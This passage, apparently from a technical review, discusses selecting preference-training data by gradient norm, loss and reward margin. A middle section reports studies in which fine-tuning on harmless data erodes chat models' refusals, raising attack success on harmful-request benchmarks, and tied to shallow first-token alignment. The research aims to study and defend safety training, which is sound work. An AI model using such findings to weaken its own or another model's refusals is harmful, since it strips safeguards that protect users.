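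Suppose parameter A usually receives gradients of about 10 and parameter B gradients of about 0.1. One example has a gradient of 10 on A only, and another has a gradient of 1 on B only, so their norms are 10 and 1. Ignoring the averaging over steps, which affects both alike, Adam divides each gradient by the parameter's usual gradient size, so their contributions become about 1 and 10. The example with the smaller norm moves the model about ten times as far. For this reason, LESS compares the target gradient with the Adam update an example would cause, rather than with the example's raw gradient. This requires a short warm-up run, because Adam's running averages, m and v, depend on earlier gradients.

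Training code commonly clips the gradient of the whole batch, scaling it down if its norm exceeds a threshold. One extreme pair can then weaken the contribution of every other pair in its batch. Some methods clip each example's gradient separately. With a limit of 1 per example, gradients with norms of 2 and 10 are both scaled down to a norm of 1, so the original difference in size no longer affects the update.

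The gradients of two pairs in a batch can also cancel. If they are opposite and each has norm 10, the pairs together contribute nothing to the batch's update, but a ranking by norm still puts both near the top. Deleting both would not change that step, but deleting only one would leave the other unopposed, so each has a large leave-one-out effect. Xia and colleagues note that dividing by batch size, by contrast, scales every example in the batch by the same amount and so doesn't change the ranking, provided that the first-order approximation holds.

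Finally, the norm depends on when someone measures it. A DPO pair whose margin climbs from 0 to 2 loses about three-quarters of its weight, and g_w and g_l change as the model trains. In supervised fine-tuning, Xia and colleagues found that gradients taken before any training selected worse data than gradients taken during a warm-up run, while a longer warm-up helped only a little. They inferred that gradients change substantially early in training and much less later. The learning rate also usually falls over a run, so the same gradient moves the model further early than late. Xia and colleagues use the average rate for each epoch so an example doesn't score highly just because it came up early.

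### Computing a norm for every example

Ordinary training doesn't produce a gradient norm for each example. Back-propagation, the algorithm that calculates gradients by passing derivatives backwards through the network, returns the sum of the gradients over a batch, and we can infer little about the individual norms from the norm of that sum. Running back-propagation separately on each example gives the individual norms. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, estimated that this roughly doubles the number of operations, but it is much slower in practice because hardware is efficient only when it processes many examples at once.

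His alternative uses quantities that back-propagation has already calculated. Consider a layer that multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W to produce z = hW. For one example, the gradient for W is the outer product of h and z̄, where z̄ is the derivative of the loss with respect to z. This means that each entry of the gradient is one entry of h times one entry of z̄. The sum of the squares of all these entries is just

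‖h‖² × ‖z̄‖².

The norm of the example's gradient is the square root of this quantity summed over the layers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient has about 17 million entries, but the calculation needs only the 8,192 numbers in h and z̄. With layers of width p, back-propagation takes on the order of p² operations per example per layer, and computing the norms adds only on the order of p.

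Language models need an extension, because the same matrix W processes every token. An example's gradient is then a sum of outer products, one per token, and its squared norm is the sum over all pairs of tokens s and t of (h_s·h_t)(z̄_s·z̄_t). For a DPO pair, the sum runs over the tokens of both responses. With 1,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, this takes about half as many multiplications as building the gradient outright. The larger saving is in memory, because the gradient's 17 million entries don't have to be stored.

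A method that uses a gradient's direction can't reduce an example to one number, as the norm does. LESS trains only a small set of added parameters, fewer than 2% of the total for Llama 2 7B, and then compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves inner products. The norm takes less storage, but it still requires a backward pass, which loss and reward margin do not. Xie and colleagues use a shortcut for reward models, replacing the difference term with the distance between the two final-layer representations, both of which the model already produces when it scores the responses.

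### Importance sampling, GraNd and EL2N

Researchers first used gradient norms to make training faster. Zhao and Zhang proved in 2015 that sampling examples with probability proportional to their gradient norm minimises the variance of the gradient estimate in stochastic gradient descent. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2017) explain in *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* that lower variance speeds up training because it increases the expected progress of each step towards the best parameters.

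The sampling method in this result divides each step by the probability of selecting that example. An example with norm 10 comes up five times as often as one with norm 2, but each time its gradient gets a fifth of the other's weight. Every step is therefore the same length, and over many draws each example has the same total effect as under uniform sampling. The theorem shows how to reach the same outcome with less noise, but it doesn't show that examples with large gradients are more valuable or which examples determine the outcome.

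Computing gradient norms was an obstacle from the start, and one early attempt with neural networks needed a cluster of GPUs for that alone. When Katharopoulos and Fleuret compared methods on handwritten digits, sampling by norm took more than 100 times as long as sampling by loss and performed slightly worse. They attributed the worse performance to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and makes the measured norms noisy.

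In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) used the gradient norm to choose training data. Their GraNd score is an image's gradient norm at a given point in training, averaged over several independently started networks. Their theoretical argument is that removing one example, with gradient g, from a training step changes the rate at which the loss falls on any other example by at most c‖g‖, where c depends on that other example and the learning rate but not on the removed example. This is the same ceiling as before, with the target gradient included in c. They note in a footnote that examples with large scores may still contribute little, because their gradients may cancel out.

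Their second score, EL2N, is the length of the error vector, which is the predicted class probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Computing it requires no gradients. With three classes, the error is about 0.12 if the network gives the correct class 0.9 and each of the others 0.05, and about 1.21 if it gives the correct class 0.1 and the others 0.8 and 0.1. EL2N approximates GraNd if the gradients of the class outputs are roughly perpendicular and similar in size from image to image. In DPO terms, it keeps the weight and treats the difference term as a constant.

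Paul and colleagues tested the scores by training new networks on the data they kept and comparing them with networks trained on random subsets of the same size. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they could drop the half of the images with the lowest EL2N scores without losing accuracy. But when they kept only 40% of the data, they got the best results by also leaving out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and more once they had given a tenth of the images random labels. The highest-scoring images tended to be mislabelled, unusual or otherwise hard to learn. Preference data contain plenty of disputed labels, so a high gradient norm there could easily reflect the same mixture.

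The original paper also reported, more surprisingly, that GraNd worked on networks with random weights, before any training. Kirsch (2023) tried to repeat this result in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, using an updated version of the original code and a separate implementation. In both, training on images chosen by GraNd at initialisation gave no better accuracy than training on randomly chosen ones. The scores correlated closely with the input norm, the overall size of an image's pixel values.

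Kirsch uses a one-layer classifier to explain the link between gradient norm and input length in an untrained network. The classifier's gradient norm is the length of the error vector times the length of the input. An untrained network gives every class roughly the same probability, so the error is about equal for every image and differences in the norm come from the input's length. Kirsch traced Paul and colleagues' original result for scores at initialisation to a bug in a software library. When the code tried to load the network saved at step 0, the library treated the zero as a missing value and loaded the latest checkpoint instead, so the scores had come from trained networks. Paul and colleagues have withdrawn the claim in a corrected version. Scores from later in training held up in Kirsch's tests.

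The first step of DPO partly resembles the case that failed. The error term is exactly equal for all pairs, and the rest of the gradient's size depends partly on surface features such as the length of the responses and how many tokens they share. The resemblance is limited because DPO starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, and its g_w and g_l reflect that learning. Retraining tests on language models are needed to determine whether the difference between g_w and g_l identifies pairs that change a model's safety.

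## Do large-gradient examples weaken a model's safety training?

Fine-tuning a safe chat model on harmless data often makes it less safe. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the size of an example's gradient predicts how much that example reduces safety, in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. Their experiments use supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, but they are the most direct test so far of how gradient size relates to a safety behaviour.

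They started with Dolly, a public collection of 15,000 harmless instructions with written answers, and calculated each example's gradient norm on the model before any fine-tuning. They made three training sets of 3,000 examples each: those with the largest norms, those closest to the median, and a random sample. They fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models on each set with identical settings. To measure attack success, they gave each model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, and had a classifier judge the answers.

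| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-7B: safety-basin score kept | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | Llama 3.1 8B: safety-basin score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 100% | 3.2% | 100% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 62.2% | 15.1% | 72.2% |
| Random | 12.7% | 72.6% | 9.8% | 78.0% |
| Closest to the median | 5.8% | 83.4% | 4.9% | 87.6% |

The three sets come out in the same order for both models. If the choice of examples made no difference, both models would produce this particular order by chance about once in 36 times. The gaps between neighbouring sets are 5 to 7 points, and Bach and colleagues don't report how much these results vary across seeds. Fraser and colleagues saw one model's unsafe answers vary by 9 points when only the seed changed, so the exact sizes of the gaps deserve little weight. In their text, Bach and colleagues say that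 median-gradient examples increase attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 2, but for Qwen it rises from 2.1% to 5.8%, which is nearly threefold.

In 2024, Peng and colleagues introduced the idea of a safety basin, the region of weights where a safety-trained model keeps refusing harmful requests. Small random changes to the weights leave refusals intact, but past a certain size of change, refusals collapse abruptly, while performance on ordinary tasks declines gradually. To calculate a safety-basin score, which estimates the basin's width, Bach and colleagues moved the weights in 100 random directions and averaged how far below 100% the attack success rate stayed. The original Qwen model scored 78.5, and the version trained on the examples with the largest gradients scored 48.8. Models with wider basins tend to withstand more harmful fine-tuning before their refusals break, so the score adds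 some information about how fragile the remaining refusals are.

### A longer sequence, and the smallest gradients

In a second experiment, Bach and colleagues trained models on four datasets in turn: Dolly, school mathematics, medical multiple-choice questions and reading comprehension. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate, averaged over the four stages and three seeds, was 36.7% after training on all the data, 31.1% with random selection and 10.2% with median-gradient selection. The corresponding rates were 44.2%, 31.9% and 18.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 16.6%, 11.8% and 6.0% for Qwen3-4B.

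Llama's attack success rates of 18.3% and 31.9% have large standard deviations, 17.3 and 23.3 points. According to Bach and colleagues, these mostly reflect differences between the four stages, so they aren't a good measure of how repeatable the result is. The order of the datasets also had a large effect. When the medical questions came before the mathematics, Llama's attack success with random selection fell from 31.9% to 7.8%, a bigger change than median-gradient selection had made in the original order. Median-gradient selection still gave lower attack success than random selection in both of the alternative orders tested (1.0% against 7.8%, and 0.8% against 15.5%).

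Selecting examples with the smallest gradients reduced attack success further, to 8.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, 13.3% for Llama and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Bach and colleagues conclude that damage to safety rises steadily with gradient size. However, no single experiment covers the whole range, because their median-gradient figures in this comparison come from the four-dataset sequence, where they did not test the largest gradients. The result could also arise because examples with small gradients change the model less in every respect, including how well it learns the task.

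Selection in the sequence depends on loss as well as gradient norm. The method first discards examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch average, which leaves about 68% of them, and then picks those nearest the median gradient norm. In one test on Qwen3-4B, Bach and colleagues kept 60% of each batch instead of the usual 20%. The gradient step then removed only about an eighth of the examples that passed the loss filter, yet attack success was 6.6%, hardly worse than the usual 6.0%. The loss filter may therefore account for much of the protection. Bach and colleagues report no run with that filter alone, so the single Dolly experiment, which ranked examples only by norm, is cleaner evidence about the effect of gradient size.

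### Why clipping barely helps

The standard runs clipped each batch's gradient to a norm of 1.0. Lowering the limit to 0.5 reduced Qwen2.5-7B's attack success only from 36.7% to 31.2%, and a limit of 0.1 gave 32.4%. If large gradients do harm by moving the model too far, tighter clipping should have helped more. Bach and colleagues infer that the problem lies in which examples produce the gradients, not in the gradients' size as such.

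Clipping a batch's gradient is a weak test of whether large-gradient examples weaken safety training, because it rescales the sum of the gradients and leaves each example's share of the update unchanged. In an audit of 10,000 Dolly examples, the average gradient norms of the low, middle and high groups were 1.35, 3.89 and 16.77. If the groups were equal in size, the high group would account for 76% of the sum of the gradient norms, both before and after clipping. The Adam-type optimiser that Bach and colleagues used also largely undoes a uniform rescaling. Clipping each example's gradient separately would be a better test.

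### Are these just the short answers?

In the same audit, the examples with large gradients had short answers and high loss. Answers in the high group averaged 11.5 tokens, against 54.6 in the middle group and 201.7 in the low group. Average loss per token was 5.23, 2.33 and 1.67 respectively. Classification questions made up 28.6% of the high group, about twice their share of Dolly as a whole. In these examples, the training answer is a word or a phrase where the model would write a few sentences. Bach and colleagues call them format mismatches.

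Gradient size could then mostly reflect an answer's length and format. The high group's answers are shorter, and if token gradients were independent, averaging over fewer tokens would make its gradient norm about 4 times the low group's. The actual ratio is about 12. The remaining factor of 3 is close to the ratio of the two groups' losses, although gradients need not grow in proportion to loss.

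Bach and colleagues report no comparison, in the main text or the appendices, between large-gradient examples and random examples of the same length, which would be the obvious control. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They ranked Dolly examples by answer length and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each of five groups of 1,000. The attack success rate showed no consistent trend with length, and it was lowest, at 1.82%, for the group with the shortest answers, which averaged three tokens. Short answers alone are evidently not what weakens safety training. The 1.82% may be misleadingly low, however, because a model trained on three-token answers may answer a harmful request just as briefly, leaving little for a judge to call harmful.

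Wang and colleagues also tested a score that adds the logarithm of an answer's length to the logarithm of its squared gradient norm, so that very short answers no longer dominate the top of the ranking. They tried it on three models and two datasets, and attack success did not fall steadily from the highest-scoring group to the lowest in any of the six cases. For Qwen3-8B on Alpaca, another set of harmless instructions, attack success was 2.9% for the highest-scoring group and 25.8% for the lowest, the opposite of what the score should predict.

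Wang and colleagues' own method compares the direction of the weight update an example would cause with two reference directions, one from training on unsafe answers and the other from DPO on safety preference pairs. When they divided out the size of each update, attack success on Dolly fell steadily from 71.3% for the riskiest fifth of the ranking to 2.6% for the safest. When they left the size in, the attack success rates from the riskiest fifth to the safest were 13.1%, 31.6%, 41.3%, 16.9% and 0.6%. The top fifth's answers now averaged 12 tokens, much like the large-gradient group in the Dolly audit, but they did less damage than the next two fifths.

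That result is hard to reconcile with the first experiment. The two teams used different test requests and training methods, and three of the four models in their Dolly experiments differ, so either result could be specific to its setting. It is therefore unclear whether short, large-gradient answers are especially dangerous. The results suggest that once a method has a usable direction, also using gradient size helps little and may even do harm. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) likewise relies on direction to filter safety-degrading examples out of a full post-training dataset.

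### The first few tokens

An older finding suggests why format might matter. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the gradient at each response token while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat. The first few tokens had much larger gradients than the rest, even when the training data was harmless. The chat model had learned to open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the new examples began with the answer itself.

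Refusals also depend heavily on those first tokens. The version of Llama 2 7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made every response begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Training that disturbs how a model opens its answers could therefore disturb its refusals as a side effect. The timing is consistent with this, because most of the damage came in the first ten training steps. On a dataset of database queries, attack success rose from 1.5% to 13.6% in those steps and reached only 14.9% after more than 600. On a summarisation dataset, it rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps and ended at 25.5%.

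This could connect gradient size with answer length. The first five tokens, where refusals begin, make up over 40% of an 11.5-token answer but only 2.5% of a 200-token one, so they get far more weight in a short answer when the loss is averaged over tokens. Wang and colleagues later found unusually high losses at the first token of an answer and, in short answers, at the last one, where the model gives a low probability to stopping. Both raise a short answer's average loss and the size of its gradient. The high loss at the end has no obvious connection with refusals, so a large gradient norm is at best an unreliable sign that an example weakens refusals at the start of an answer.

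Qi and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the training loss to keep the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. Attack success after fine-tuning fell from 23.4% to 3.2% on summarisation and from 15.4% to 3.2% on database queries, with almost no loss of task performance. But a weak constraint applied equally to every token did about as well on these two datasets, at 3.9% and 3.3%. On a third harmless dataset, of school mathematics, ordinary fine-tuning did little damage (3.3%), and attack success was 2.0% with the first-token constraint and 4.0% with the uniform one. For harmless data, then, a weak uniform constraint may be enough. The evidence for focusing on the first tokens is much stronger for deliberately harmful data, where the weak uniform constraint failed almost completely.

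### When size can stand in for direction

A gradient norm doesn't show whether an example strengthens or weakens refusals, but when a safe model is fine-tuned on harmless data, nearly all examples may affect refusals in the same direction. Qwen2.5-7B started with an attack success rate of 2.1%, so the rate could fall by at most 2.1 points but could rise by almost 98. The training data also contain few or no refusals that would reinforce the model's existing behavior.

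A standard approximation makes this more precise. Let L be a loss that is low when the model refuses harmful requests, h its gradient, H its matrix of second derivatives and δ the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. Then

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + h·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

If safety training has brought the model close to a minimum of L, h is close to zero and the last term is positive or zero whichever way δ points. Moving twice as far in a given direction then does four times the damage. The size of an update could therefore predict harm even if its direction is unknown, provided that the curvature is similar in the directions that training takes. This is only a sketch of why size might matter, because L may be flat near the minimum and rise steeply farther out, and a quadratic approximation would not capture that shape.

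Some evidence supports the idea that large-gradient examples weaken safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 random Alpaca examples, and attack success on a set of harmful requests rose from 6.2% to about 76%. When they instead used the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data, attack success still reached 52.7%. On two versions of the model with extra safety training, which started at 0%, these examples gave rates of about 54%, compared with 83% and 63% for random ones. The 100 examples that ranked lowest on the score that combines gradient size with answer length gave rates between 62% and 71%, which were lower than random for two versions of the model and higher for the third. Selecting examples by gradient direction reduced the damage, but none of these sets avoided it.

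How far training moved the model mattered a lot. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, the same model's rate was 2.4% after 100 examples. That was slightly below its starting rate, so training on harmless examples does not always erode refusals. After 5,000 examples with LoRA, the rate rose to 44.8%.

Wang and colleagues tracked how the weights moved during harmless fine-tuning. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights moved steadily along the direction that training on unsafe answers produces, and hardly at all along the direction that safety DPO produces. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, safety fell only slightly during the fastest part of this drift and collapsed later, as expected if the model were leaving a basin. The overall drift therefore seems to have a fixed sign in this setting. Individual examples still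 vary, since the direction-based ranking separated a group with 71% attack success from one with under 3%.

Bach and colleagues suggest another reason why gradient size might be predictive: large-gradient examples pull the model back towards its state before safety training. As evidence, they report that training on large-gradient examples left the model's predictions closer to the pretrained model's, and farther from the original chat model's, than training on median-gradient examples did. They also compared each example's gradient with the difference between the pretrained and aligned weights (pretrained minus aligned), using the 1,000 weights that safety training had changed most in each part of the network. In the parts of the final layer they highlight, larger gradients tended to have higher cosine similarity to this difference, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.41, so gradient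 size accounts for at most 17% of the variation in similarity. They found no such relationship in the middle layers.

The sign of the cosine is also a problem. A training step goes against the gradient, so a positive cosine with "pretrained minus aligned", as the paper defines the two vectors, means the step moves those weights away from the pretrained model. The result supports the paper's explanation only if the code reversed one of the vectors and the paper doesn't mention it. The paper describes this analysis as preliminary, and its selection method doesn't depend on it.

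### Preference pairs push both ways

None of this carries over easily to preference data, where training on a pair can make a model either more or less safe. Wang and colleagues trained models with DPO on 10,000 safety pairs to find their safety direction, and moving the weights of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B along it made both models safer. But Lu and colleagues found that training on general-purpose pairs cut a model's refusals by about 32 points. A single dataset can contain both kinds of pair. OLMo 2's, for example, includes the mocking poem and the refused insults. Even in a pair built for safety, the preferred response may be unsafe. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes filtering out model-generated pairs in which the preferred response is unsafe but less harmful than the alternative.

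After 100 harmless examples had broken a model's refusals, Guo and colleagues brought attack success back to 0% with only ten safety examples. Ranking examples by gradient size doesn't show which ones weaken refusals and which restore them.

No published study appears to have ranked preference pairs by gradient norm, retrained a model on the selection and measured its safety. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, where a fixed ranking by gradient norm is one of the methods they compare. Each of their 4,134 pairs matches a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, and they test only mathematics. They argue that large gradients often come from pairs where the loss curves sharply, which makes the updates unstable. High-curvature pairs caused sudden spikes in the gradient norm in 21% of the steps that included them, compared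 with 5% for low-curvature pairs. This is a reason to distrust large gradients when training a model to reason, but it does not show whether they would make a model refuse more or less often. *ActiveDPO* (2025) also uses gradients to choose preference pairs, but to measure uncertainty about which response is better.

Applying the Dolly recipe to preference data could backfire. Standard DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so the shortest answers would probably no longer have the largest gradients. In the reward models that Xie and colleagues studied, pairs comparing a refusal with a compliant answer had larger gradients on average than reasoning pairs. If the same holds in DPO, a developer who discarded the pairs with the largest gradients to protect a model's refusals would remove many of the pairs that teach it to refuse.

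## Do loss and reward margin pick out the preference pairs that matter?

Loss and reward margin carry the same information in DPO, and both take little enough compute to calculate for datasets of hundreds of thousands of pairs. Researchers usually call a pair difficult if its loss is high and its margin is small or negative. Some papers recommend discarding difficult pairs, and others recommend training almost entirely on them. Nearly all of these papers judge the trained model by the quality of its answers, as scored by another model, and not by refusals or other behavior that reflects its values.

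### Opposite ends of the same ranking

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, first measured the order in which models learn preference pairs. For each of 300 held-out pairs, they recorded the training step after which the pair's margin stayed above 0.4. The order was largely the same across four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, each trained ten times with different data and seeds.

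Measuring margins after every update takes a lot of compute, so they used held-out loss instead. They split the data in half, ran DPO on one half, measured the loss on the other, and then swapped the halves. They repeated this for three random splits and scored each pair by its average loss across the three models that had not trained on it. This score correlated with the learning step at 0.92 to 0.93.

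They then trained four SFT models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two public datasets. From UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs based on GPT-4's scores, they kept the easiest half. From a cleaner set of 7,000 pairs, they kept the easiest 60%. On both datasets, all four models did better when trained on the easy pairs than when trained on the full data in random order. Sorting the easy pairs by difficulty made little further difference, so the gain came from leaving out the hard ones.

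AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge to compare a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. Mistral 7B had a win rate of 28.9% after training on the easy half of UltraFeedback, compared with 12.5% after ordinary DPO. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 25.3% and 15.5%. Correcting for answer length reduces the gain from 16.4 to 12.0 points for Mistral and from 9.8 to 6.7 points for Llama.

Even these figures probably overstate the benefit of selection. Gao and colleagues took the ordinary DPO results from an earlier paper, and their main comparison includes no model trained on a random half. They also chose to keep 50% after seeing win rates on the same 805 prompts, though with a different judge. Their random-order runs are a fairer baseline, and in those runs the difficult UltraFeedback pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% on average.

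Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend choosing the pairs with the smallest margins instead. They calculated margins with a Llama 3 8B model that had already finished preference training, using its SFT version as the reference. They then trained a different model, the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B, on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

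| Dataset | Smallest-margin 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000 pairs) | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork (77,000) | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The smallest-margin pairs beat random ones by only 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points if each judgement is a simple win or loss. The smallest-margin pairs did better in all four comparisons, which is some evidence of a real advantage. But a random tenth of the data also came within 1.3 points of the full dataset every time, and beat it on Skywork, so matching the full dataset with 10% of the pairs is only weak evidence that a selection rule works.

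Qi and colleagues favor pairs with small margins, arguing that these have larger gradients. A smaller margin does increase the weight σ(−Δ) in the formula for the gradient norm, but the norm also depends on the difference between the two responses' gradients. In their argument, they also set aside negative margins as undesirable, because a negative margin means the scoring model disagrees with the label. However, their ranking puts the most negative margins first.

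There may be many such pairs. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), the rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one in 20–30% of pairs in popular datasets. If the Llama model disagreed with the labels that often, it would favour the rejected response in every pair in the smallest-margin 10%.

One of their results suggests that the extreme end is harmful. When they selected 5% of SHP instead of 10%, the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model trained on the selection fell from 70.6% to 62.8%. The smaller selection still had about 19,000 pairs, whereas about 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback were enough to reach 73.3%. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and bad labels are an obvious possible cause.

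### The case for large margins

*Less is More* (2025) reports that margins in three common datasets cluster around zero, and treats this as a sign of ambiguous labels. The loss fell much more slowly on pairs with margins near zero than on pairs with larger margins. The paper's selection method combines the margin from an external reward model with the margin from a small language model trained briefly with DPO on 2,000 random pairs.

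*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) adds a theoretical argument by proving a tighter bound on DPO's convergence when the data favour pairs whose rewards and model probabilities both differ widely and in the same direction. Fast convergence is useful, but it doesn't determine which behaviour the model learns, and a pair can be easy to fit because it agrees with what the model already does.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) tests reward margins by building pairs from 200 sampled responses per prompt. In most cases, the best pairs had a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean reward and a rejected response two below it. Trained on these pairs, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than with conventionally built pairs. Training on pairs with small margins gave poor results, although it never left the model worse than before DPO.

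Building pairs this way changes the responses as well as the margin. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen response, and that a wider contrast between chosen and rejected responses helps largely because the chosen ones are better. Some of the apparent benefit of large margins may therefore come from training on better answers.

The word "margin" also refers to two quantities. The explicit margin is the difference between the scores that a reward model or judge gives the two responses. The implicit margin is Δ, which depends on the model in training. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, found that the two often give contradictory ratings of the same pair. They rank pairs by how far the implicit margin falls short of the explicit one, so a pair ranks highly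 if its explicit margin is large and the model has not yet learned the difference. They report that this rule beat existing margin-based metrics across several models and training objectives.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, arrive at a similar rule from the gradients. They want a model to write in a particular user's style, and they give each response an external quality score q. They take the inner product of a DPO step with the gradient of expected quality. If the two responses' gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and the model is still close to the reference model, a step on the pair improves quality in proportion to

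σ(−Δ) × (q⁺ − q⁻).

According to this formula, a small or negative margin magnifies the label's effect on the model, so difficult pairs are the most useful when the chosen response really is better and the most harmful when the label is wrong. Both recommendations could therefore work, on different data. The formula assumes perpendicular gradients, which is a simplification, but Jin and colleagues argue that the same qualitative conclusion holds as long as the correlation between the gradients is limited.

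### Training on thirds

Zhang and colleagues estimated each pair's influence by taking the inner product of its gradient with the average gradient of 3,000 UltraFeedback validation pairs. A high score means that a gradient step on the pair should help the model predict UltraFeedback's other labels.

They ran DPO for five epochs on 5,000 pairs with two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B. At the end of each epoch they scored all 5,000 pairs, sorted them into thirds, and continued training from that checkpoint on each third alone. They tracked the loss and margin on 300 other pairs.

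Training on the lowest third of pairs raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero, which means these pairs taught the model to prefer the wrong responses. Training on the middle third steadily lowered the test loss and raised the margin. When the model trained on the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, while the average margin kept growing.

Loss and average margin can rise together because increasing a pair's margin hardly reduces its loss once that loss is low. Two pairs with margins of 1 have an average loss of 0.31. If the margins become 5 and −1, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 0.66. Zhang and colleagues infer that the top third of the influence ranking overfits the model to a narrow set of preferences, and they recommend keeping the middle of the ranking.

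Their appendix offers a second reason to distrust both ends. Suppose a share ε of the validation labels is wrong, and that the resulting error in the validation gradient is equally likely to point in any direction, with variance s² per parameter. The error in a training pair's influence then has variance

ε² s² ‖g‖².

The scores of large-gradient pairs are therefore the least reliable. These pairs are also more likely to rank at the top or bottom, because a pair with a small gradient can't have a large inner product.

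The experiment is limited because it measures DPO loss on 300 pairs from the same dataset, not the model's answers, and includes no random third for comparison. The highest third also helped at first, so its rank depends partly on when training stops.

### Two substitutes for influence

To avoid computing gradients, Zhang and colleagues propose two scores. One is the reward margin. The other, LossDiff, requires an auxiliary model trained on the validation set, with parameters θ_val:

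LossDiff(d) = ℓ(θ; d) − ℓ(θ_val; d).

LossDiff is positive if training on the validation set also lowers the loss on pair d. If that training was a single small step, θ_val = θ − η∇L_val, then to a first approximation LossDiff would equal η times the inner product of ∇ℓ(d) and ∇L_val, which is the influence score. In practice the auxiliary model trains for a whole stage, so the match is looser.

On Qwen3-0.6B, LossDiff had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 and a rank correlation of 0.80 with influence. On Llama 3.2 1B, the reward margin's correlations with influence were 0.67 and 0.66, respectively. Scoring took five minutes, compared with ten hours for gradients, but the five minutes don't include the time needed to train the auxiliary model.

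These correlations show only that the cheaper scores reproduce a gradient-based estimate, not that they predict the result of retraining.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the selections overlap, dividing the number of shared pairs by the size of the smaller selection. At the first two checkpoints, the overlap with the influence-based selection was 0.66 to 0.70 for LossDiff, 0.60 to 0.70 for the margin, and 0.70 to 0.78 for a rule that requires a mid-range value on both. Two unrelated selections that each keep a fraction f of the data would have an expected overlap of f.

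They don't state f for these comparisons. Their final method keeps the middle 80% on each score, but two 80% selections must overlap by at least 0.75, and the margin's lowest overlap is 0.60, so f was evidently smaller here. Another analysis in the appendix uses the middle 60%. If these comparisons did too, the margin's 0.60 would be no better than chance, and the combined rule's 0.78 would be a moderate improvement.

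By the fifth epoch on Llama, the margin's correlation with influence had fallen to 0.06, but the overlap was still 0.55. If the two scores were almost unrelated by then, the overlap expected by chance must be near 0.55. This inference is rough, because scores can be related in ways that a correlation misses.

### Why the pairs with smaller weights looked better

The positive correlation between margin and influence is surprising at first, because the weight σ(−Δ) falls as the margin rises. For a DPO pair, influence is proportional to this weight times the inner product of g_w − g_l with the validation direction. Two invented examples show how a pair with a lower weight can have a higher influence.

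| Margin Δ | Weight | Inner product with validation direction | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | −2 | −1.46 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.54 |

The pair with the negative margin has nearly three times the weight, but it pushes against the validation set. In this experiment, the pairs that DPO weighted most heavily tended to help least. The result concerns only the weight, not the full gradient norm.

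A likely reason is that the margin reflects how well a pair agrees with the rest of the data. During the first epoch, most of the updates that change a pair's margin come from other pairs. The margin rises if those updates move the model in the direction the pair favors, and falls if they move it the other way. The validation pairs come from the same dataset, so they favor much the same direction as the training pairs. With more epochs, the model also memorizes individual pairs, including those that contradict the rest, and the margin then reflects agreement less well. The fall in correlation from 0.67 to 0.06 fits this account.

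### What retraining showed

The stronger evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' retraining experiments. They trained a model for one epoch on 48,908 UltraFeedback pairs, computed both scores, removed the top and bottom 10% of pairs on each, and retrained on the remaining 64%. The table shows how often the resulting models beat their own SFT versions on 805 AlpacaEval prompts, corrected for length.

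| Training pairs | Size relative to full set | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 78.4% | 63.9% |
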